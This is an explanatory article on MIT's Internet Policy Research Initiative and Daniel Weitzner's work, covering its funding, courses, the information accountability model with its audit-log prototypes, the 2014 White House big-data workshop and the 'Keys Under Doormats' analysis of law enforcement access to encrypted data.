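# The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative and Daniel Weitzner's work on AI accountability

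## The initiative, its director and its way of working

The Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies public policy on computing, including privacy, cybersecurity, network design and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Daniel Weitzner, who trained as a lawyer and served in the Obama White House, founded it in 2015 and still directs it. The group is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and draws on engineers, social scientists and management scholars from across the university. Much of Weitzner's research builds on a 2008 paper on information accountability, the principle that it should be possible to find out how information has been used and to identify improper use. He and his colleagues have since applied the same principle to AI.

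MIT's *Internet Policy Research Initiative*, an entry in the university's catalog, lists six fields of research: cybersecurity, privacy, networks, machine explanation and accountability, the security of critical infrastructure, and "the Internet experience". The initiative's own 2025 list adds the decentralized web and App Inventor, a visual programming tool simple enough for children to build phone apps with, and places the work on AI under "AI policy".

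MIT CSAIL's staff profile of Ilaria Liccardi, updated in February 2026, lists Weitzner, Hal Abelson, David Clark, Lalana Kagal, Karen Sollins and Gerald Sussman among the initiative's leads. Taylor Reynolds, the technology policy director, runs it day to day, according to the website of MIT Future of Data, a sister program.

### Weitzner before IPRI

Weitzner worked in advocacy before research. Lawfare's *Daniel J. Weitzner* describes him as a former deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and as founder and deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group in the same field. His official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Daniel Weitzner*, more accurately describes him as "a founder", since several people started the center. He joined MIT in 1998 and led public policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium,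 which sets technical standards for the web. In 2011 and 2012 he was the White House's deputy chief technology officer for internet policy.

The official biography says he "was responsible for" two documents from that period. Consumer Reports reprints the same biography, so it is not independent evidence. Given his post, he probably had a leading role, but both texts came out of larger processes, one inside the US administration and the other among governments.

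The first was the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the White House published in February 2012. It set out seven principles: individual control, transparency, respect for the context in which people gave their data, security, access and accuracy, limits on collection, and accountability. The administration wanted companies to adopt them through enforceable codes of conduct and asked Congress to make them law, but Congress never passed the draft bill that followed in 2015. The country still has no such law. FPF, a privacy think tank, reported that a House subcommittee voted unanimously in May 2024 for a draft American Privacy Rights Act, but it did not become law. In June 2026 ITIF, a technology think tank, was still advertising an event on "The New Push for a National Data Privacy Standard".

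The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Internet Policymaking Principles more easily. It agreed on them in 2011 and made them a formal recommendation that December, which gives them political weight but does not make them legally binding. Under the fourteen principles, governments should, among other things, protect the free flow of information, limit the liability of companies that carry other people's content, and make policy together with industry and civil society.

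The OECD's privacy guidelines had included an accountability principle since 1980, so the word "accountability" in the 2012 document is not enough to show that the White House drew on the 2008 paper.

### Founding, names and money

IPRI began with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, a charity created by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. In November 2014 the foundation announced $45 million for new university programs on cybersecurity policy, with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. It said its total commitment to the field was $65 million over five years, the largest by any private donor to that point. Stanford focused on the trustworthiness and governance of networks, Berkeley on the possible long-term futures of cybersecurity, and MIT on developing metrics and models that policymakers could use.

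Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014) named Weitzner as principal investigator of the MIT program. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2014), lists a 60-month term, so the MIT grant averaged about $3 million a year.

The foundation funded a "Cybersecurity Policy Initiative". By the launch on March 12, 2015, it was called the "Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Research Initiative", according to CRN's *MIT Leaders Tackle Cybersecurity Threats With Hewlett Grant* (2015), and it later dropped the first two words. The broader name suits the work better, since privacy and AI were never only security problems. At the launch, the policy group was one of three parts of a larger effort. The other two, according to Schaffhauser's *MIT Formally Kicks Off Cybersecurity Work*, were a CSAIL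 program to design systems that resist attack or repair themselves afterwards, and a consortium at MIT's Sloan School of Management on the human side of security, where studies had traced up to 80 percent of incidents partly to authorized users.

In May 2017, MIT News' *New funding enables work on Internet policy and cybersecurity for key infrastructure* announced that IPRI was also distributing $1.5 million in seed grants to five projects. One paired the economist Andrew Lo with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan to build a platform where firms could safely pool data about cyber risk. Another grant went to Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban studies, for a guidebook on negotiating with people who attack city infrastructure. The other three projects dealt with automated discovery of attack routes into water and transport networks, spyware in traded goods, and data systems for Indian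 cities. R. David Edelman, another former White House official, had arrived that March to direct a new project on technology, the economy and national security. He had advised the president on technology and economic policy, according to an item in Benton Institute's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* that noted his arrival.

The original grant ran out around the end of 2019. In June 2021 the Hewlett Foundation awarded another $1 million for twelve months. Its grant record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2021), describes this as bridge funding to keep IPRI's research, teaching and outreach going within the Schwarzman College of Computing until it had long-term money. The college is MIT's large new home for computing, and its brief includes the social and policy effects of the technology. It was then hiring 50 faculty members. According to the record, IPRI had been playing "the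 central role" in the college's policy mission since 2020. Such descriptions usually come from the applicant, so this one is better evidence of how IPRI presented its role at MIT than of how much the college relied on it. The record does not identify the source of the long-term money.

### From officials' questions to policy options

Weitzner has explained the group's purpose by describing what he lacked in government. He told Catherine Caruso, who wrote about his teaching for an MIT website, that his White House office needed technically grounded research to assess policy options and that it was "frankly hard to figure out who to hire". In 2014, The Hill's *MIT wants to set drone cybersecurity policy* quoted him describing a field with "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science". The Hewlett announcement compared this to making environmental policy with no way to measure carbon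 in the atmosphere.

The catalog entry describes a method based on this diagnosis. Researchers first meet officials, companies and civil society groups, sometimes in private, to learn how a new technology is affecting things that a society values. Those conversations help determine which systems the group builds and what it tries to measure in its engineering research. The group also uses them to develop policy options that account for what the technology can and cannot do, and then presents those options to officials. Students work on the research throughout, so that some of them will later be the kind of people an office like Weitzner's could not find.

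A briefing in June 2014, before IPRI existed, illustrates the step of taking research back to officials. CSAIL's Information Policy Project, a forerunner of IPRI, held the briefing with a committee that advises members of Congress on the internet. It covered new measurements of internet congestion by MIT and a research center in San Diego. The briefing was timed to coincide with the Federal Communications Commission's consideration of net neutrality rules, which would limit how far internet providers could favor some traffic over other traffic. Congressional Internet Caucus Advisory Committee's *New MIT-UCSD Study Measures Internet Congestion* (2014) said that the research "will help inform" that debate, but the announcement came too early to show whether it affected the rules.

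Much of what the group reports about its influence shows only that it has access to policymakers. The catalog entry reports "significant progress" in engaging them, and the engagement it lists consists of conferences, speeches and visits. Showing influence would require evidence that a decision came out differently because of the research, and officials rarely record that. Because the group starts from officials' questions, it may also be slow to take up problems that no official has noticed yet.

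### Two courses, and what became of the students' bills

Teaching is the oldest part of the method. In 2005 Weitzner was already teaching internet law at MIT with Abelson, a computer scientist, and the anthropologist Mike Fischer, in a course called *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). Its successor, Foundations of Information Policy, covers the history of internet policy, privacy, free expression, surveillance, intellectual property and trade. In spring 2026 the class met for three hours a week and focused especially on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *MIT COURSE 6.4590* (MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative, 2026) opens with the question of what thirty years of internet policy can teach about "pressing AI policy questions". Students complete a long project with a mentor from the policy world, and the course can lead to research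 with IPRI.

The second course, Privacy Legislation: Law and Technology, took the idea further by having engineers write law. As Caruso describes it, fifteen law students from Georgetown University in Washington came to MIT for a day of joint instruction with fifteen MIT engineering students, and the class then met weekly by video. Groups of two law students and two engineering students spent the semester drafting a bill on one technology. At the end, the MIT students flew to Washington, where each group defended its bill before a panel. Over the years, panelists included senators, federal trade commissioners, company policy staff and advocates.

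One group studied smart speakers and thermostats. Andrew Bartow, a computer science student, recalled reading the companies' privacy policies alongside the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the main US statute on government access to electronic messages. The group concluded that police could use such devices to learn intimate details of life inside a home without a warrant. Drafting a remedy was harder because it had to address privacy concerns without blocking new products or legitimate investigations. Another group, which included the cryptographer Sunoo Park, drafted rules on when police may obtain location data from personal devices. The course could teach students that writing such a bill requires both engineers who know what the devices record and lawyers who know where the statute stops.

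There is less evidence of what happened to the bills afterwards. The MIT catalog says law journals picked up final projects and state legislatures requested them. Weitzner told Caruso that some proposals had interested state policymakers and legislators, and that technology law reviews at Yale and Harvard had published others. Georgetown Law's *Joint course* lists topics, including body cameras, smart cities and the surveillance of immigrants, but doesn't mention later use. None of these accounts names a state, a sponsor or a bill that a legislature introduced or enacted. Publication in a law review is a real result for a student project, but any effect on legislation remains the teachers' own claim. That claim is also modest, since legislators can take an interest in a proposal or request it without acting on it. The course has also ended, at least in this form. Georgetown dates it from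 2015 to 2019, although the catalog describes it in the present tense.

### Company members and the question of independence

Foundations were not IPRI's only source of money. On April 6, 2021, two months before the bridge grant, IPRI and CSAIL launched the Future of Data, Trust, and Privacy initiative, with Weitzner and the computer scientist Srini Devadas as directors. MIT News' *MIT launches new data privacy-focused initiative* lists American Family Insurance, Capital One and MassMutual among the founding members. The initiative works on ways to analyze data jointly while keeping it private. Weitzner said he wanted to shorten the time between new policies and the software that puts them into effect.

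Each member company has a say in the work through a seat on the executive committee, alongside the faculty and research directors and the executive directors of CSAIL and IPRI. MIT CSAIL's *Governance* describes the companies' role as raising problems from industry, sharing good practice and saying what tools they will need. According to a price list from MIT CSAIL (2025), membership of one of the laboratory's industry initiatives costs $180,000 to $250,000, with a three-year initial commitment, and includes a board seat. Companies on a cheaper tier may attend events but have no "vote on which projects to fund", which implies that full members do. According to an MIT CSAIL slide deck, such a consortium usually has 8 to 12 companies and funds three to seven projects a year. If the fee is annual, as on the other tiers, a full consortium would bring in roughly $1.4 million to $3 million a year,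 about the scale of the first Hewlett grant.

Insurers and banks hold a great deal of personal data, and at IPRI they help choose research on how to govern such data. There is a good case for this, since privacy tools that ignore how firms store and share records tend to go unused, and IPRI says it listens to everyone affected. But a company has more reason to fund a tool that makes compliance cheaper than a study of whether it should hold the data at all. Members at the launch said they hoped for technical tools to manage new privacy laws more efficiently. The governance page mentions no rule for projects that touch on a member's own business. None of this shows that a sponsor has altered a finding. Any effect is more likely to be on which questions the initiative funds, and readers of the published papers would have trouble seeing it.

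### IPRI in 2025 and 2026

The group remains active, but its finances are hard to determine from public sources. The bridge grant ended in mid-2022, and neither the catalog entry nor the 2026 staff profile lists a budget, headcount or current main funder. The Future of Data initiative continues under an interim managing director, according to its MIT CSAIL contact page.

IPRI made its most direct recent approach to the federal government in 2025, when the administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. *AI action plan recommendations* (2025) appeared under MIT CSAIL's name, and IPRI notes that it worked on them with CSAIL's director, Daniela Rus, and other researchers there. Most of the document argues for research money, energy supply and retraining for workers. On regulation, it advises the government to apply the laws that already govern medicine, transport and finance to AI used in those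 fields, give enforcement agencies the resources and expertise they need, and fund research on explaining AI systems and protecting privacy. It leaves open whether AI needs new laws.

The laboratory has a stake in some of this advice, since it asks for more of the federal funding on which computer science departments depend and recommends public-private partnerships in consortia "such as CSAIL's Future of Data Initiative". The document also allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so a federal policy that used a passage from it might not show where the passage came from.

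## Information accountability: judging how data are used

In *Information Accountability* (2008), Weitzner and five co-authors argued that privacy rules should focus on what people and institutions do with information, because nobody can reliably control where it goes. The co-authors were Abelson and Sussman of MIT, Joan Feigenbaum of Yale, James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. The National Science Foundation and IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, supported the work.

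### The argument

Most security systems rely on access control, deciding in advance who may see a piece of information. On the web, the same fact is often stored in several databases, and analysts can infer private facts from public ones, so restricting access to one copy protects little. Asking people for consent does not solve the problem either. The World Wide Web Consortium, where Weitzner led policy work, had designed a system called P3P that could let users decide on every request for their data. Weitzner and his co-authors concluded that a full version would overwhelm people with choices, many of them about future uses that nobody could predict.

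Their next premise is that the harm often comes from how information is used. Their example is Alice, whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins a support network for parents. Later an employer turns her down for a job, and she suspects that a background check found this activity and marked her as a likely source of high health costs. Under a rule about disclosure, the question would be whether the bookseller, the search company or the chat service leaked something. In the authors' view, the employer did the harm by using the information to refuse her the job. Alice may even want other parents to know about the illness, which secrecy would prevent.

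The example suits the argument because it involves a single decision by an employer who can be taken to court. The paper also mentions that people who feel watched may avoid controversial reading or associating with certain people, a harm that requires no such decision. Limits on how data are used reduce this harm only if people trust those limits.

The authors then note that, offline, nothing physically stops people from breaking most laws. People mostly comply anyway, partly because it is easier and partly because someone may later check what they did and penalize them. Weitzner, Abelson and McGuinness had made this point in *Transparent Accountable Data Mining* (2006) by asking their audience how many of them followed most laws, how many had read them all, and how many had ever been to court.

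Their model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It lets credit bureaus collect and analyze a great deal about people's finances but restricts how others may use the results. In the paper's summary, they may use them for lending and hiring but not for marketing. Consumers may see their files. A lender or employer who turns someone down must identify the data behind the decision, and a bureau that fails to correct an error faces financial penalties. The paper calls the law a success over 40 years but gives no figures on errors or violations.

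"Information Accountability" concludes that computer systems should make the use of information visible, so that someone can check it against the rules and hold people responsible for misuse. Apple had taken a simple step in this direction in 2007, when it began selling some songs without copy protection but with the buyer's name in the file. Anyone could copy such a song, but the copy would show who had bought it.

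### Privacy as control over use

The proposal changed a definition that had shaped computer security for decades. In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of people and institutions to determine when, how and to what extent information about them "is communicated to others". In 1974 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave computer scientists a similar definition, the ability to determine "whether, when, and to whom" information is released. Engineers could implement that definition because a program can grant or refuse a request for a file.

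The 2008 paper rewrites Westin's sentence so that people determine how others use information about them "lawfully and appropriately". In *Architecture of Accountable Systems*, a lecture in Bergen that August, Weitzner (2008) quoted Saltzer and Schroeder as the traditional view and replaced "communicated to" with "used by". The new wording gives up some individual control, because a person can keep a secret alone, but legislators and courts decide which uses are lawful.

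Weitzner still supported access control, which he called vital for protecting sensitive information and anonymity in *Beyond Secrecy* (2007). But in the 2006 talk, he and his colleagues complained that privacy protection was strict about collection and loose about use, and they wanted to move the main point of control to use.

### How an accountable system works

The design in the 2008 paper has three parts. Each computer that handles personal data keeps a log of how people use the data. A policy language expresses the rules in a form a program can process. A reasoning program compares the log with the rules and reports whether a given use complies. The design needs no central authority or single vocabulary, because the authors expected different communities to develop overlapping sets of terms.

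In his Bergen lecture, Weitzner applied such a system to an invented case. A man with drug-resistant tuberculosis is in a coma, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cannot ask him whom he has met. It gets his phone records from a company called XPhone and contacts everyone he might have infected. Later, a man named Bob Same asks XPhone to repair his line. The operator sees that the CDC has obtained his records, guesses that he has a contagious disease and refuses to send anyone.

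The relevant rule is a Massachusetts law against excluding an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual" from a program or activity "solely by reason of his handicap". Weitzner's group translated it into its own policy language, AIR. The translated rule has three nested conditions, and the software searches the log for a match to each.

| Condition in the rule | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Someone refused a request and had a reason | The operator refused Bob's request for a repair |
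| The request was for something that would benefit the person asking, who is in Massachusetts | The repair would have benefited Bob, a Massachusetts customer |
| The reason involved health information | The operator thought Bob had a contagious disease |

When all three match, the program reports that the refusal does not comply with the Massachusetts policy. It also records the facts and rules behind this conclusion and uses them to explain it, with one view for ordinary users and another for lawyers. The program does not flag the CDC's search, because this rule covers only the refusal.

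The translation is looser than the statute because it doesn't check whether Bob is "otherwise qualified", whether health was the only reason, or whether he has a disability. It also needs a log entry showing that the operator acted on health information, and an operator who wanted to discriminate could write that no technician was free. A 2006 talk at MIT CSAIL suggested a partial solution for sensitive areas such as health records, where the law could require an organization to provide proof of permissible use with any decision against a person. The organization could still give a false reason.

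### A prototype for police data

A larger test used real state laws on criminal records. It involved fusion centers, which are offices where US state and federal agencies pool information about terrorism, crime and emergencies. A transfer between two states may have to satisfy the laws of both, and checking every combination by hand is impractical. In *Prototyping Fusion Center Information Sharing*, Waterman and Wang (2011) describe a system they built at MIT to check transfers automatically.

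A user enters the sender, the recipient and the document. The program gathers facts about all three from the agencies' servers and asks the user for anything missing, such as the purpose of the request. One test document concerned an invented offender, Robert B. Guy. Massachusetts allows the release of a criminal record if, for example, the crime carries a possible sentence of five years or more and the offender is still in prison, on probation or on parole. Guy met both conditions, since tags in the document listed a maximum sentence of 20 years for his offense and showed that he was on parole. The program gives its answer in one sentence. A "Why?" button opens the full reasoning, and a "Lawyer" view gives a shorter version with citations to the law.

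The system handled all six planned scenarios. It took 10 to 60 seconds to work through 27 facts about the sender, 25 about the recipient, six about the document and 35 rules, which allow about 142,000 combinations. This was fast enough for fusion centers, which told the researchers that they produced few reports a day, but much too slow for screening travelers at a border. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the results depended on how accurately the law had been translated into rules. Some analysts who saw a demonstration wanted to start using part of the system immediately. A supervisor worried that managers would use it to monitor whether individual analysts knew the rules.

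The prototype judged transfers before anyone made them, so it also served partly as access control. MIT CSAIL's *Accountable Information Usage in Fusion Center Information Sharing Environments* describes a tool that would approve some transfers automatically, advise a human on others and support a later audit of them all. It also says that nobody will second-guess analysts' well-informed decisions afterwards. But an audit is useful only if someone can question those decisions, partly because the program may have misread the law.

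The Department of Homeland Security backed a second phase. MIT CSAIL's *Accountable Information Usage in Distributed Information Sharing Enviroments Project* lists scale, approximation and validation as unsolved problems and announces a plan to move the prototypes into operation. It does not name an agency that adopted them.

### Logs, vague rules and lasting harm

The approach assumes that people are more likely to follow rules if they expect someone to notice violations. This assumption was the "key hypothesis to be tested" under the group's National Science Foundation grant to study accountable systems, according to the award text reprinted by Grantome. The project's final report describes working software, readable explanations and workshops with lawyers and regulators. It reports no experiment on whether people complied more often, so the central claim about behavior rests mainly on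 the analogy with law.

The logs themselves are a privacy risk. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), which Weitzner co-wrote with Feigenbaum, Hendler and others, acknowledges that nobody wants a record of every mouse click and that it is unclear how to prove compliance without one. The tuberculosis case illustrates the danger, although Weitzner used it to make a different point. The operator guessed at Bob's illness because she could see a record of the CDC's access to his data. Someone has to decide who may read the logs, so the system still needs access control.

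Vague rules are a problem for any automated system, and Feigenbaum and colleagues use them to argue for accountability. Under US copyright law, a researcher may copy a journal article for a small group but not for a whole university, and people often need to read a work before they know how they want to use it. Similarly, in an emergency, a doctor treating another practice's patient could get the records at once by giving her medical ID and a reason. Auditors could check later that the emergency was real, which access controls cannot do well in advance.

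The 2011 paper also reports objections from two researchers, Sloan and Warner, who argue that computers are poor at expressing privacy rules and applying them in context, that people disagree about what is appropriate online, and that companies have little incentive to maintain accountable systems. Feigenbaum and colleagues accept that accountability alone will not solve these problems. After-the-fact review still has an advantage because a human judge can interpret a vague rule once the facts are known. But if humans must settle the hard cases, the software mostly helps them find those cases.

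Some harm also cannot be undone. In *Beyond Secrecy*, Weitzner described a computer vision experiment at Berkeley that recorded Iranian students protesting against human rights violations in Iran. The researchers put the images on a public website, which endangered the students' relatives at home. The department removed them once it understood the risk, but someone could already have used them. No American privacy law could punish the foreign government that posed the threat, and Weitzner accepted that such cases call for anonymity and access control. His approach works best against employers, lenders and agencies that are subject to the same courts as the people they harm.

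### Accountability or deterrence?

Detecting misuse achieves little without consequences, and the 2011 paper includes punishment in its definition of accountability. A person or organization is accountable under a policy if every violation they commit carries some chance of punishment, meaning that they end up worse off than if they had not committed it. To make this comparison, the model removes the violation and everything it caused from the sequence of events.

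In the paper's example, a man shoplifts a rare book, crashes his car, sells the book for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. The comparison keeps the crash and the prize, which had nothing to do with the theft, and leaves out the theft and the sale. A fine punishes him only if it results from the theft and, in money terms, exceeds the $5,000 he made. If the court fined him $25,000 whenever another customer bought a book, he would be poorer, but the fine would not punish him for stealing.

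Punishment in this sense can happen without a judge. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people who misstate what the item is worth to them do worse on average, even if nobody finds out. Under the model, they are accountable although they never explain themselves to anyone. This is one reason Feigenbaum and colleagues ask whether "deterrence" would be a better general term. They also worry that "accountability" suggests formal proceedings and the loss of anonymity, which could discourage people from adopting the systems.

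The word "deterrence" also has drawbacks. A one-in-a-million chance of a large enough fine would meet the definition but deter hardly anyone. The word also leaves out explanation and correction, which are much of what the credit law provides. A rejected borrower benefits from learning the reason and getting an error fixed, even if nobody pays a penalty.

Weitzner kept the older term, and in 2014 he played down punishment, at least inside organizations. Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2014) told the White House in *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and Big Data* that finding out why a rule failed should be separate from assigning blame, because blame makes people defensive and less honest about the facts. This advice is sensible for a compliance office but harder to reconcile with the theory that people follow rules because they expect consequences.

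### The 2014 White House workshop

Those comments followed a workshop on big data and privacy at MIT on March 3, 2014. President Obama had announced a 90-day review of the subject in a speech on intelligence gathering that January. Future of Privacy Forum's *White House/MIT Big Data Privacy Workshop Recap* traced the events to Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA) the year before. The White House (2014) said it wanted to hear from technologists, businesses, civil society and academics, and MIT hosted the first of three university events. The White House science office, MIT's Big Data Initiative and Weitzner's Information Policy Project organized the MIT workshop, with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

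Dice's *White House Officials Quiet on Data Privacy at MIT Event* relayed a report that officials on stage would not discuss privacy with the audience or other speakers. John Podesta, who led the review and spoke by phone because of snow, did take questions, according to MIT News' *MIT, White House co-sponsor workshop on big-data privacy*. Asked whether searching data for patterns without prior suspicion conflicted with the Fourth Amendment, he said the review was trying to work that out.

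The technical talks covered several ways to protect data during analysis. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft explained differential privacy, under which a calculation should give almost the same result whether or not the database includes any one person's data. A number called epsilon measures the remaining difference, and she wanted anyone publishing an analysis to publish its epsilon too. Other researchers presented ways to compute on encrypted data, including one that slowed database queries by about 30 percent.

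John Guttag of MIT gave the best evidence for the 2008 paper's view. To predict which hospital patients were at risk of infection, his group had needed their home ZIP codes, their rooms and the identities of the rooms' earlier occupants. He said the work would have been impossible with anonymized data. In such cases, privacy depends on how researchers use the data.

MIT's *Big Data Privacy Workshop* (2014) records that Weitzner cited the chief judge of the US court overseeing foreign intelligence surveillance, who had said that the court could not independently verify how often the government broke its privacy rules. Weitzner presented accountable systems as a way to make such checks. He acknowledged that a policy language rich enough to express legal detail might become slow to process. He also acknowledged that malicious insiders posed a challenge and that some legal questions would still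 need a human decision.

The legal discussion considered a hypothetical in which MIT combined students' coursework, health and dining data, and government agencies then asked for student data to look for possible terrorist recruits. The panel included the NSA's compliance director and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts foundation. David Hoffman of Intel called for a comprehensive US privacy law. Mark Gorenberg, an investor, said it was too late to limit data collection and that rules should govern how data are used. He cited a recent article by Craig Mundie of Microsoft, so the idea was also entering the debate from outside Weitzner's group.

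In their comments a month later, Weitzner and colleagues asked companies to show how data actually flow, in addition to publishing their policies. They wanted limits on use to carry more weight where consent was impractical. They based their advice largely on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, so Weitzner was partly recommending a framework he had worked on in government.

The White House published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values* in May 2014. It called for draft legislation based on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and discussed putting more emphasis on responsible use and less on notice and consent. A companion report from the president's science advisers recommended that policy focus more on the uses of data than on their collection. The 2008 paper took a similar position, but Weitzner's group was probably one of several influences. Mundie was one of the advisers,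 the administration had supported the bill of rights since 2012, and Data & Society (2014), which co-sponsored the New York workshop, says its event helped inform the White House report.

### Later systems and tools

The paper's influence is easiest to trace in work by people close to its authors. Waterman and Wang cite it as the fuller account of the ideas behind their prototype. For *Accountable systems*, an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Berners-Lee and Kagal, Seneviratne (2014) built and tested HTTPA, a version of the web's basic protocol that tracks the use of information. This extended the idea beyond the police prototype to the exchange of information on the web generally.

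Weitzner also took the idea to companies. By early 2015 he was calling for tools with a rule language simple enough for privacy staff to use without technical help, a shared store of rules, automatic real-time checks, and continuous monitoring that explains any violation. In *Information accountability at a scale that matches the scale of Big Data*, Crompton supported the approach and compared it to financial auditing. Ordinary shareholders rely on auditors because they cannot inspect a large company's books themselves, and he thought customers would need a similar signal that a company was handling their data properly. He also expected companies to game the rules, as Enron had done despite its auditors. The 2008 design has organizations keep their own logs but leaves open who should audit them.

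## Security studies: encryption access, internet voting and cyberattack losses

People can hold governments and companies to account for their computer systems only if someone can check what officials and executives say about those systems. IPRI's security researchers have done some of this checking in studies of police access to encrypted data, a phone voting app and the cost of cyberattacks.

### The FBI's case for exceptional access

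Exceptional access is a built-in way for law enforcement to read encrypted data. Police could get warrants for many kinds of messages, but by 2014 companies were less and less able to hand them over in readable form. After Snowden's leaks about the NSA, Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default, and Apple said it could no longer bypass a customer's passcode. Some messaging services had also adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys.

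In October 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark", meaning that they had a court's permission to read evidence but often lacked the technical ability. He said the bureau wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that it made more sense for companies to design in access from the start than to add it later. In January 2015, after the *Charlie Hebdo* murders in Paris, Prime Minister David Cameron said Britain should not allow any means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant.

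That July, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), in which they examined whether anyone could build such access without creating unacceptable risks. Weitzner led the work, according to MIT News. The group included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent modern public-key cryptography. Most of the group had written a 1997 report on key escrow, a plan, which the US government gave up in 2000, to leave copies of everyone's keys with trusted companies. Officials had not published a design for the new proposal, so the group worked out the most natural one and looked for its weaknesses.

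### Spare keys and their risks

In that design, the sender's device encrypts each message with a fresh key. It encrypts one copy of this key for the recipient and another for an escrow agent, an organization that holds a decryption key on behalf of the police. Officers with a warrant take the encrypted message to the agent, which decrypts the message key for them.

This would reverse forward secrecy, in which devices agree on a new key for each session and delete it afterwards. An attacker who breaks into such a system can read messages sent during the break-in but not earlier ones. The escrow agent would have to keep its key, because police may need to read a message months after it was sent, and anyone who stole that key could read everything ever encrypted with it. Weitzner told MIT News that this was like leaving sensitive papers in an unlocked office instead of shredding them. Many systems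 also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it, so an agent who could read messages could also forge them.

Police access would also make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add the feature, and they would struggle to test it because police would use it in secret. Developers already find encryption difficult. Weitzner (2016), in *Testimony of Daniel J. Weitzner*, cited a study of 11,748 Android apps in which only 12 percent used the available encryption libraries correctly. He also described a long-lasting flaw that began with US rules in the early 1990s requiring weak encryption in exported software. The rules later ended, but many programs kept the weak option, and in 2015 it turned out that attackers could exploit it to intercept traffic to about 12 percent of the million most visited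 websites.

The third danger is that a store of spare keys would attract spies and thieves. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but the police want access quickly. Abelson and colleagues give an example from Greece, where someone used the wiretapping functions of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Vodafone had not bought those functions, which arrived in an upgrade, so it lacked the auditing tools that went with them. The case is good evidence that outsiders can turn a police feature against the government. It is weaker evidence about a system with working audit logs, which a careful government would presumably require, though the logs might reveal a theft only after the thief had read the messages.

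### Which governments would get access?

The authors thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. They asked whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China must give the Chinese police access. They also asked whether, for a message between the United States and China, both governments would hold a key and both would have to approve a request. German and French organizations might refuse to use products that the FBI could unlock. An FBI key in every phone sold in America would not cover phones that travelers bring in, which are often the ones that matter in terrorism cases. Criminals could also buy software from a country that did not cooperate.

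Better cryptography would not answer these questions. A government that wants access only within its own borders would still have to decide whether to block foreign apps that do not comply. "Keys Under Doormats" asked officials to publish a detailed design before proposing a law, and urged legislators to reject any mandate without one.

### The FBI's reply and the testimony to Congress

Comey was not persuaded, and told senators on July 8, 2015, that the experts might be right about the difficulty, but he was not sure they had really tried. He had a point, since failing to find a safe design does not prove that none exists. Weitzner later told Congress that he had found only one academic computer scientist who questioned the group's finding, a Dutch researcher who accepted most of the arguments but said they did not prove that secure access was impossible.

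The authors also cited a 1992 warning from an FBI unit that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Instead, the police gained far more information from digital technology than they lost. This is a reason to doubt predictions that police will broadly lose access to evidence, but it does not help an investigator whose only evidence is on a locked phone. The report also does not estimate how many investigations encryption had stopped, so it is much stronger on the drawbacks of access than on the benefits.

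Early in 2016 the dispute centered on one iPhone, owned by the employer of a man who took part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI sought a court order to make Apple sign a special version of its operating system that would help investigators get into the phone. Phones check this signature to confirm that software is genuine, and Apple refused to sign a weakened version. The FBI then found another way to unlock the phone.

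On April 19, 2016, Weitzner testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He repeated the three technical objections and advised against extending a 1994 law that makes telephone companies prepare their networks for wiretaps. That law covered a few mature American companies with similar services and an existing regulator. Internet companies are much more varied, change their products quickly and often operate abroad, and no single agency regulates them. He also warned that helping with one phone might be fairly safe, but a company that had to answer thousands of requests would need a permanent system, whose keys or unlocking software could leak.

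Weitzner suggested that Congress give the FBI more resources for digital investigations and study which kinds of company assistance carried little risk. He also wanted Congress to consider how far metadata, such as location records, could replace the contents of messages. Using metadata also raises privacy concerns because, as he noted, it can reveal a person's intimate partner or daily movements.

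He told the subcommittee that the group's technical analysis had been "largely accepted". As evidence, he quoted the US defense secretary, the head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ and a vice president of the European Commission, who had all spoken against mandatory back doors. None of them mentioned the report in the quoted remarks, and officials responsible for defending networks had their own reasons to want strong encryption. Later that year, despite the GCHQ chief's view, the British Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which lets ministers order companies to maintain the technical ability to provide access.

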